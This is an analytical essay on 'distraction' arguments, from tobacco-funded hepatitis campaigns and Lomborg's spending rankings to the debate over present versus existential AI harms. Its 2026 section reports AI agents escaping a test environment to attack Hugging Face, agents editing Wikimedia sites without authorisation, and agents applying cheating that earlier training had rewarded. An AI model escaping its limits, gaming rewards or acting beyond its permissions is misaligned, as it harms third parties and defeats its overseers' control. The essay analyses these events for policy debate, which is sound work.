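British American Tobacco used something close to a redirection argument in China. Muggli, Lee and colleagues (2008), in *"Efforts to Reprioritise the Agenda" in China*, studied internal documents that the company had to hand over in litigation. From 1997 to at least 2002, it funded the Beijing Liver Foundation, which ran exhibitions, broadcasts and a medical hotline about hepatitis. A 1999 company report gives one purpose as "to divert the public attention from smoking and health issues to liver diseases".

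Hepatitis was a serious problem in China, and some of the foundation's work probably helped people. But hepatitis doesn't explain lung cancer, so learning about it gave nobody a reason to think better of cigarettes. The company was competing for attention, particularly the health ministry's, and it admitted it couldn't credibly approach the ministry itself. The foundation's website also carried studies playing down the danger of secondhand smoke. By 2007 the ministry estimated that secondhand smoke was killing more than 100,000 people a year and that only 35 percent of citizens knew it was harmful.

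The documents prove what the company intended, but they don't show that the ministry changed its priorities or that more people would have known about secondhand smoke if the foundation had never existed.

#### What the industry gained

The industry managed to move money into research it liked. Science's *Tobacco Money Lights Up a Debate* reports a 1992 survey in which 52 of 95 American medical schools had received tobacco funding. That doesn't mean the schools took scientists away from studying smoking, since some of this research might not have happened without the money.

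*Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?* blames the industry's disinformation as a whole for significant delays in dealing with smoking. It is hard to say how much of the delay came from distraction, because the companies were also denying the evidence and hiding what they knew. A 1998 legal settlement dissolved the research committee's successor, and a 2006 court ruling barred the companies from re-creating it.

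The reasoning was bad even on the information available at the time. By 1950 a leading American medical journal had published evidence linking smoking to lung cancer, and research on asbestos gave no reason to doubt that link. People were right to worry about asbestos and went wrong only if they concluded that cigarettes were safer than they had thought.

### Poverty and disease before climate spending

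Bjørn Lomborg, a Danish political scientist, has argued for more than twenty years that governments should put poverty and disease ahead of expensive cuts in carbon emissions. Unlike Schaffner, he takes X seriously. He accepts that warming is real and harmful, but argues that the money for those cuts would do more good elsewhere.

In 2004 he organised the Copenhagen Consensus, which asked eight economists how governments could do the most good with an extra $50 billion, particularly for people in poor countries. His book on the project, *Global Crises, Global Solutions* (2004), describes the method. Specialists proposed projects in ten areas and estimated the costs and benefits, and other specialists criticised the estimates. Each of the eight economists then ranked the projects, and the median of their rankings decided the final order.

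HIV prevention ranked first out of 17 projects, at a cost of $27 billion. Vitamins and minerals for malnourished people ranked second, at $12 billion. Freer trade, which needed little public money, was third, and malaria control was fourth, at $13 billion. Together, the top four would have used up the whole budget. The last three were climate proposals: two carbon taxes and the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on cutting emissions.

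#### Discounting

The economist William Cline, who wrote the climate paper, had calculated that the benefits of all three climate proposals would exceed their costs. His result relied on a low discount rate of about 1.5 percent, which means that a benefit counts for about 1.5 percent less with each year people have to wait for it. Several economists involved in the project thought this rate was too low.

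At a discount rate of 1.5 percent, preventing $100 of damage a century from now is worth about $23 today. At 5 percent, it is worth 76 cents. The choice of rate matters far less for malaria nets, because they save lives soon. A $100 benefit in ten years is worth $86 at the lower rate and $61 at the higher one. An economist who prefers the higher rate can therefore put climate spending last without disputing anything about the climate.

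Critics object that high discount rates make the suffering of future people count for almost nothing just because it comes later. Lomborg replies that people in 2100 will probably be much richer than the poor are now, so an extra dollar does more good today, and that richer countries will cope better with a hotter climate. This is a good reason for some discounting, but it assumes that growth will continue, and growth is most likely to fail in the worst climate outcomes, when people would most need help. The argument also relies on averages, and some of the people harmed in 2100 may still be poor.

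#### The fixed budget

The economist Jeffrey Sachs attacked the project in Nature in 2004, partly because its $50 billion budget was very small compared with what rich countries could afford. With a larger budget, the panel could have funded many more of the projects on its list, and climate spending would have competed with the weaker ones instead of with HIV prevention.

The two kinds of spending may not come from the same budget. A government that funds HIV prevention has to pay for it, but one that introduces a carbon tax collects money, and the cost falls on people and firms that use fuel. In principle, the government could spend the proceeds on malaria nets.

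Lomborg replies to such objections that resources are always limited, and that governments that refuse to rank their options still choose between them, only less openly. He is right, but this doesn't show that cancelling a climate policy would send money to the poor. His argument depends on a high recovery rate, which the project assumed by giving the panel a single sum to divide.

The ranking also depended on which climate projects the panel considered. When Lomborg repeated the exercise in 2008, with $75 billion and 30 projects, emissions cuts alone came last again, but research into low-carbon energy came 14th. By 2010 he was calling for spending $100 billion a year on climate, much of it on such research. So the ranking supports moving money from one climate policy to another more than it supports moving money away from climate altogether.

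The 2004 ranking probably didn't move much money. The United States had announced its large AIDS programme in 2003, before the panel met, and the Kyoto Protocol took effect in 2005 although the panel had ranked it second to last. The American government credits the AIDS programme with saving about 25 million lives, which suggests that the panel was right to rate HIV work highly. But the programme ran alongside climate policy rather than replacing it, so its results don't test Lomborg's advice. Most of the benefits of cutting emissions in 2005 would also still be in the future.

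Lomborg's case is much better reasoned than the flu articles. He published estimates of what the next dollar would achieve, so critics could see which assumptions to dispute.

### How far the cases generalise

Four cases, especially famous ones, can't show how often redirection arguments are right. People remember the flu articles because COVID-19 spread. If it had died out like SARS, the same articles would look sensible, and hardly anyone would mention them. The Beijing documents are public only because of lawsuits, so companies that nobody sued may have done the same thing without anyone finding out.

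The cases are also poor evidence about recovery rates. Nobody measured what readers did after the flu articles or where the money saved on cleaning went, and Lomborg's budget was hypothetical. We also can't observe how 2020 would have gone with different headlines.

A single case is enough to show that a mistake is possible. The flu articles show that a danger with a much smaller toll today can become the larger one within months, and the asbestos research shows that a true claim about Y can support a false conclusion about X. Redirection is not always a fallacy, though. The advice on cleaning worked as an argument because its supporters had studied X closely enough to show that most of the effort going into it was wasted.

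## The dispute over present and future harms from AI

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training more powerful systems for six months. That May, more than 350 executives and researchers signed a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. People who had spent years documenting harm from existing systems objected to both and have continued to object.

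### The case for redirection

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, was among the first to warn about the present harms of AI. Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023) reports that she and Joy Buolamwini found that facial-recognition software misclassified darker-skinned women up to 34.7 percent of the time, compared with 0.8 percent for white men. Police have since arrested people because of false matches. In 2023 Detroit police held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for 11 hours over a carjacking she had nothing to do with. Gebru lost her job at Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models, though Google says she resigned.

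The pause letter cited that paper. Within days DAIR (2023), the institute Gebru founded, published a reply from her and three colleagues. They argued that harm from AI follows from what people and companies do with it, so regulators should focus on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices. They supported some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but complained that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these proposals (quoted in Fox Business, *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*).

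In June the editors of Nature told people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday. According to Swoboda and colleagues, the editorial warned that fear of doom feeds a race between nations, which brings tech companies investment, weakens calls for regulation and makes a war with AI-powered weapons more likely. The philosopher David Thorstad added that politicians benefit too, because they can discuss future AI instead of their failure to deal with present AI. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told El País in 2024 that the destruction of humanity was very unlikely and that focusing on it distracted from more important things.

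The dispute resumed in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, left Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. His colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade above 10 percent. Within days, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX called for a slowdown.

In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) argued that it hardly matters whether tech executives believe their warnings of extinction, because the warnings are convenient for them either way. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) thought many of the warnings were sincere but wanted urgent laws on fraud, deepfakes, copyright and AI-generated child abuse images.

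Branko Marcetic's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (Jacobin, 2026) gives two military examples. It cites a CNN report that an American military analyst used a chatbot to describe a Chinese ship's cargo. The chatbot's description falsely included parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and military planes had taken off to support a boarding before officials noticed the mistake. The article also cites Bloomberg's reporting on an American strike that killed scores of Iranian schoolgirls. Military staff had reportedly cut the time they spent choosing targets from hours to minutes, assuming that an AI tool would catch any errors.

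Marcetic accepts that people should worry about superintelligence as well, so he is mostly asking for consistency. The ship example also shows how hard it is to separate the two kinds of harm. As he points out, a war between the United States and China could turn nuclear, so an ordinary chatbot error might have helped cause a catastrophe.

These writers argue that present harms have known victims and often known remedies, while talk of extinction takes up attention, gives the wrong people authority, benefits AI companies and delays regulation. Their argument does not depend on extinction being impossible. Each of these claims needs to be checked separately.

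### Attention

Erich Grunewald, who works in AI governance and is closer to the people who fear catastrophe, complained in late 2023 that both sides were asserting an answer without looking for evidence. He compared several indicators from before and after that spring, when the risk of human extinction from AI was suddenly in the news.

For Google searches, he used a simple causal model that assumed general interest in AI affects searches about both extinction and present harms, and that nothing else affects both. He then estimated how searches for 14 topics changed when interest in existential risk rose by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation. A change of 0.3 standard deviations would move a topic from its average level of interest to a level higher than it has 62 percent of the time.

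| Search topic | Estimated change | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Emily Bender, a critic of extinction warnings | +0.4 | 0.20 to 0.59 |
| Algorithmic Justice League, Buolamwini's campaign group | +0.3 | 0.06 to 0.49 |
| Algorithmic bias | +0.2 | −0.03 to 0.39 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 | −0.24 to −0.02 |
| Copyright | −0.3 | −0.44 to −0.10 |

Grunewald found no effect distinguishable from zero for the other nine topics, such as algorithmic bias. He concluded that talk of extinction had not reduced interest in present harms, except possibly copyright. That exception may mean little, because the word "copyright" covers so much besides AI.

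However, the two topics that clearly gained attention were a critic and a campaign group, while the two that clearly lost attention were subjects. Some people may have looked Bender up because she was arguing about extinction. Critics also gained Twitter followers faster during and after that spring, but more interest in someone who studies biased software doesn't necessarily mean more interest in the software's biases.

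The grants he found are more encouraging. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021, then $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, nearly four times as much per year. Ford's support for DAIR rose from about $330,000 a year to $550,000. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. But foundations take months to decide on grants, and his list shows no renewal of the two-year, $1 million grant that the MacArthur Foundation gave DAIR in 2021.

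Grunewald did find one sign of crowding out. At the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risks covered subjects related to existential risk. The organisers said existing national and international processes could handle bias and job losses better. This division of labour is reasonable if those processes are working, which the critics doubted.

There is less evidence for 2026. Marcetic links to stories in the New York Times, CNN and the Washington Post about AI's effects on students and the military, all published between 15 and 22 September, when the extinction debate was at its height. So the debate didn't drive present harms out of the news, but we can't tell from a few prominent stories whether they would have received more coverage without it. Repeating Grunewald's search analysis for September 2026 would be a better test.

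One influential person's attention can also shift. The podcast episode *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* (Bender and Hanna, 2026) treats a panel that Senator Bernie Sanders held on the existential threat of AI as another stage in his "descent into doomerism". Sanders has spent his career on labour issues, so a lasting change in his priorities would matter, but one panel isn't enough to establish it. That would require comparing his speeches and bills on workers before and after he took up extinction risk.

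### Who is heard as an expert

Complaints about expertise are harder to test with search data. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball finds it odd that a junior researcher's resignation set off a political scramble, when Nick Bostrom had published a book on the same danger in 2014. He blames a habit of assuming that people who build AI must know best. The presenter of the BBC's Newsnight could only answer "Wow. Oh my god" when Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, said that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable".

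Ball is right that she should have asked how anyone arrived at the figure. People who build language models learn a lot about training and testing them, but an extinction forecast also depends on how governments would react, what weapons an AI system could obtain and whether people could shut it down. Hubinger's job doesn't make him an authority on all of that. The same applies to hopeful forecasts, such as Demis Hassabis's suggestion that AI could eliminate all disease in a decade or so, which Ball says dismays drug developers.

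But unexamined claims should be examined, which means more coverage of speculative harms, at least for a while. It is also unfair to ask only worried people to show how they reached their estimates, since Mitchell's "very unlikely" is an estimate too.

Price and Connelly (2023) replied to the Nature editorial in *Nature and the Machines*, where they defended listening to people who give warnings. Huw Price is a philosopher, and Matthew Connelly directs a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk. Their main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather could make its seals fail. They admit the comparison is imperfect, because those engineers had designed the shuttle's rockets, whereas nobody has yet built the AI that people fear.

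They make a better argument about the consequences of mistakes. An emergency room tests many healthy people with mild chest pain because an unnecessary test does little harm, while sending home a heart patient can be fatal. The worse a possible failure, the more unlikely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. For AI, they suggest a crude upper limit of about one in ten million, the risk of a serious accident on a commercial flight, and Hubinger's estimate is a million times higher.

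That is a strong reply to anyone who says extinction deserves no thought. It is a weaker argument about how much effort extinction deserves, because the emergency room rule works only when false alarms do little harm. If Gebru and Thorstad are right, false alarms about extinction enrich the companies and leave people like Woodruff without protection. Price and Connelly don't estimate that harm. They say it is absurd to assume that people can't worry about two things at once, which fits the experiments of Hoes and Gilardi, but legislatures have less room to take up both issues than readers have to worry about both.

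### Company interests

Gebru has pointed out that some of the people warning about AI are investing heavily in it. Lennard observes that those who profit from AI may also profit from spending on AI safety. Talking about extinction can make a company look responsible and its product sound powerful.

Industry figures have also used the distraction argument. In 2023 and 2024 Nick Clegg, then president of global affairs at Meta, said that current problems deserved full attention and that predictions about future AI were speculative. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, criticised the focus on doomsday at the British summit. Some people in the Trump administration hold similar views. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* quotes Sriram Krishnan, a tech investor and White House adviser, calling the idea of imminent human-level AI "a distraction and harmful". The writer links such remarks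 to people who fear too much regulation.

If officials like Krishnan persuade people to stop worrying about extinction, there is little reason to expect that concern about present harms will grow. Gebru wants attention to move from extinction to accountability for companies, but someone who thinks regulation is smothering the industry may be content for people to worry about neither. Both can call extinction a "distraction", so a critic of AI companies should check who else is repeating the argument and what they hope will follow.

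The evidence on the motive for the September 2026 warnings is mixed. Lennard finds it suspicious that they came as opposition to data centres and classroom AI was growing, but they also came soon after a long report on an attack by OpenAI's agents, which explains the timing at least as well. She acknowledges that AI shares fell, which isn't what a sales campaign should achieve. Others have suggested that the executives wanted an excuse to slow down their enormous spending. A theory of self-interest that can explain both raising investment and cutting it is hard to disprove, so it is little help in judging any particular warning.

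### The legislative record

If talk of extinction delays regulation of present harms, laws passed since 2023 should be slow to deal with them. Some prominent measures are:

| Measure | Present harms | Catastrophic risks |
|---|---|---|
| President Biden's executive order, October 2023 | Bias, fraud, privacy, job losses | Safety tests of the most powerful models |
| Bills introduced in Congress, June to November 2023 | Deepfakes, election interference, workers' rights | Little |
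| European Union's AI Act, 2024 | Bans on some uses, duties for AI in hiring | Duties for the most powerful general models |
| California's frontier AI law, 2025 | Little | Published safety plans, reports of serious incidents |
| California's companion chatbot law, 2025 | Protection for users, especially children | None |
| AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in Congress in 2026 | Agents that escape their limits | Loss of control over more advanced models |

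The two broadest measures, Biden's order and the European act, cover both present and future harms. Buolamwini called the order "quite comprehensive". President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Most of the bills in Congress did not pass, but Congress had been failing to pass technology laws long before its members discussed extinction.

California's record offers evidence for both sides. Its governor vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk in 2024. In 2025 he signed one into law but vetoed a bill that would have stopped employers from relying on AI alone to fire people. A supporter of the distraction claim could see that as concern about catastrophic risk displacing concern about present harms. But opposition from business groups is a simpler explanation for the veto, and he signed the chatbot law the same day. In September 2026 the state was again legislating on AI-only dismissals, along with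 AI auditing. Bills take months to draft, so this is weak evidence of how that month's headlines affected lawmakers, but they were still addressing AI in the workplace after three years of extinction warnings.

The Kill Switch Act responds directly to events that have already happened. *AI #179 Part 2*, an issue of the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, quotes one of the Act's sponsors, Ted Lieu, as saying it aims to deal with models that have escaped their guardrails or had too few.

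### Why Narayanan changed his mind

In March 2023 Arvind Narayanan's blog, AI Snake Oil, published *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*. The post argued that the pause letter was right to treat misinformation, the effect on jobs and safety as risks, but misdescribed them. By 2025 he had dropped the idea that warnings like the letter's distract people from present harms. Sharing Hoes and Gilardi's results, he wrote that he wanted to "explicitly admit that I was wrong about the distraction argument". He added that he had changed his mind more than a year earlier, so their experiments weren't the reason.

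The experiments tested only individual opinions, but Narayanan thought the fear hadn't come true for the coalitions of campaigners that influence policy either. He said that since Biden's order, the AI safety and AI ethics coalitions had often benefited from each other, even though they generally didn't want to work together.

His point about coalitions is plausible. Officials drafting an order on AI can add a section on fraud more easily than they can start a separate order, so whoever gets AI onto the agenda helps everyone who has a proposal about it. But his main example comes from an administration sympathetic to both groups. Under a hostile one that accepted few proposals, the groups might compete with each other, or each might suffer from the other's unpopularity.

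### Complaints in the other direction

Mowshowitz generally rejects claims that one concern distracts from another, but he argues that campaigns on present harms have already damaged work on existential risk. He says these campaigns made the word "safety" so unpopular with the Trump administration and many in Congress that officials stopped listening, although they would engage with existential risk once someone explained it.

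Mowshowitz bases his claim on his impression of Washington and offers no count of meetings or votes. Krishnan's remark is evidence against it, since he dismissed imminent human-level AI directly, and his colleague David Sacks said that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". At least those two had objections to X that were unrelated to bias campaigns. Still, it is possible for a concern to lose support because people associate it with other causes, as Mowshowitz describes.

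Critics also accuse people who fear catastrophe of belittling other harms. Hinton told CNN in 2023 that Gebru's concerns "aren't as existentially serious" as machines taking over. When Rolling Stone India asked whether he stood by this, he said that a takeover was the more serious threat but that bias and discrimination were happening now and "need to be confronted urgently". Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for decades, has complained that smaller modern problems derailed the effort to stop AI killing everyone.

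In his second answer, Hinton ranks the problems, but people can still work on a problem they rank lower. Yudkowsky's complaint is a distraction claim with X and Y reversed, and it needs the same evidence as any other distraction claim. Rumman Chowdhury, who led Twitter's AI ethics team, offered Rolling Stone India an explanation for such rankings: people who worry most about AI catastrophe tend to be white, male or rich enough to escape structural inequality, so other dangers seem larger to them. Their circumstances may well affect which dangers they notice, but can't show whether those dangers are real.

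Some people have refused to choose between addressing present harms and future ones. In the 2023 article *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, the doctoral researchers Brauner and Chan argued that dealing with present problems could help prevent extinction. Gebru herself signed a statement on AI harms alongside researchers from Google DeepMind. When the former White House adviser Alondra Nelson shared the statement, she cited a working group that thought both present harms and uncertain future ones needed urgent attention, according to VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement*.

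### How the incidents of 2026 changed the argument

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* calls it the first publicly known case of AI agents planning and carrying out such an attack on their own. In October, Willison (2026) discussed another intrusion. Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, had reported that agents made unauthorised edits to its sites and placed heavy demands on them, apparently starting in May.

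An AI agent attacking a stranger's computers without instructions used to be a speculative harm, but it is now a present one that researchers can start to count and study for causes. People who dismissed all fear of uncontrolled AI as science fiction in 2023 were wrong about this harm.

People disagree about what the attack showed. Lawfare describes one camp, including the head of Hugging Face, that admired the models' ability, and another that thought the attack confirmed its fears about existential risk. Mitchell, whom Ball cites, blamed OpenAI. The company had switched off safeguards that normally prevent hacking and had accidentally left the agents a route to the internet, and its staff could have shut them down at any time if they had been paying attention.

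These readings are more compatible than they sound, since a badly supervised system can also be very capable. But Mitchell's facts are the main reason the attack doesn't settle the question of extinction. To destroy humanity, an AI that entered a computer system would also have to keep going after people noticed, resist being switched off and gain some means of killing billions of people. The incidents include no examples of these things.

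They should still change people's estimates a little. Suppose two people think such an attack was twice as likely if AI is on a path to catastrophe as if it isn't. The one who had put the chance of catastrophe at 1 percent should now put it at about 2 percent, and the one who had put it at 10 percent should now put it at about 18 percent. The evidence raises both estimates but does little to settle their disagreement. Someone who had expected capable agents to misbehave in poorly secured tests should hardly change her estimate.

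Ball objects to reports that the agents had "gone rogue", because the phrase puts the blame on software instead of on the company that ran it. Gebru and her colleagues wrote something similar in 2023. This argument doesn't conflict with fear of future AI, since a person who expects more dangerous systems has even more reason to want their owners held responsible.

### Positions between the camps

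Two writers in Breakthrough Journal, both long-standing sceptics of predictions of environmental doom, take the incidents seriously but do not accept the talk of extinction. They see no sign that the agents acted on wishes of their own. They say earlier training had rewarded undetected cheating, and the agents applied what they had learned when OpenAI gave them impossible tasks and a poorly secured environment. They compare such tests to flights that push a prototype aircraft to its limits, and say there is no clear evidence of such dangerous behaviour in commercial models with reasonable safeguards.

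The comparison with test flights is fair regarding the purpose of testing. But Hugging Face was harmed by a test it never agreed to, like someone whose house is hit by a crashing prototype.

They advise worrying about catastrophe instead of extinction. They cite a 2025 RAND study that concluded that nuclear war couldn't cause extinction because there aren't enough warheads to kill everyone. A war that killed hundreds of millions would still be catastrophic, so they argue that extinction is the wrong standard and that debate about it has taken time from the obvious danger of people misusing AI. This is another redirection argument, but its Y is largely speculative too. Y also shares most of its remedies with X, since a safeguard that stops a terrorist from using AI to make a weapon might also stop an AI system from making one.

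In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport denies that Anthropic or OpenAI can build superintelligence but thinks the attempt could still do damage. On that view, superintelligence will never arrive, but the race to build it counts as a present harm.

Acemoglu's position has become more complicated since 2021. In August 2026 he told Lichtenberg (*Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis*, 2026) that he rejected both the people who trust that AI will be good for everyone and those who deny that it can do anything. He praised AI's work on mathematical proofs, but said there was little evidence of wide adoption outside coding and that customer service employment had barely changed. He blamed social media for a habit of escalating every argument to get attention.

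He now wants to redirect the technology instead of people's worries. "We need to redirect AI", he said, towards tools that make workers more effective. This avoids most of the problems with his 2021 advice, because nobody has to stop worrying about anything. Like that advice, it still relies partly on a forecast. He fears that liberal democracy couldn't survive if 50 to 70 percent of people lost their jobs, and by his own account very little of that job loss has happened so far.

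### Remedies that overlap and remedies that conflict

Mandatory incident reporting is the clearest example of a remedy that serves both sides. Platformer notes that OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the July attack for six days but did not have to publish so much detail. Mowshowitz writes in *AI #185* that the company had decided not to disclose an earlier incident involving a wiki. If the law had required reporting, the public would have learned about both, and a similar law could require police forces to report arrests based on false matches. The two kinds of report would go to different specialists, but each needs a definition of an incident, a deadline and a penalty for failing to report.

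Audits for present and future harms overlap less than they appear to. To look for bias, an auditor compares how a hiring program treats equally qualified men and women. An auditor looking for catastrophic risk might test whether a model will help with a weapon or evade its controls. Passing one test is no evidence of passing the other. Both kinds of audit need a legal right to inspect a company's systems and auditors who are independent of the company paying them. Campaigners on both sides could work together to secure these conditions, then argue about which tests should come first.

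Liability works best for present harms. If a court makes a company pay for a wrongful arrest that its software caused, the company has a reason to improve the software. The incentive weakens as the harm grows, because a company worth $100 billion can't pay for $1 trillion of damage, and nobody could sue after an extinction. Compulsory insurance could help with harms between these extremes, since the insurer would have its own reason to check the company's precautions. Liability is therefore of some use to people who worry about extinction, but they need other rules as well.

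In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp ask for a debate about responsibility instead of superhuman AI, though they say they take long-term risks seriously. That position is workable for much of what legislators might do next, because the remedies for present and future harms overlap.

The two sides are most likely to clash over open release, in which a company publishes a model's internal parameters and anyone can run, study and change it. Narayanan and others who favour openness see this as a way to keep AI fair and transparent, because outside researchers can look for bias without the company's permission and small firms don't have to depend on a few large ones. But users can also remove the safeguards, and the company can't take the model back. Someone who thinks the next model could help to start a pandemic will regard releasing it as an irreversible mistake,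 even if doing so would help researchers expose a great deal of discrimination.

Restricting the most powerful models to a few licensed companies gives a government fewer places to watch, which helps if the danger is an uncontrolled system or a terrorist. But it also gives more power to the companies that Lennard and Gebru most distrust, and could protect them from competitors. Mowshowitz sees the same conflict among people who fear catastrophe, because measures against a dangerous concentration of power can make it harder to control AI, and vice versa.

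Legislators can reduce these conflicts but not remove them. They could let companies publish less capable models freely and require tests before the release of stronger ones, or give independent researchers access to models that stay closed. Licences could limit what companies charge and require them to admit auditors. Under each compromise, someone must still decide when a model is too capable, and that decision depends on how likely a catastrophe is, which is what the two sides disagree about most.
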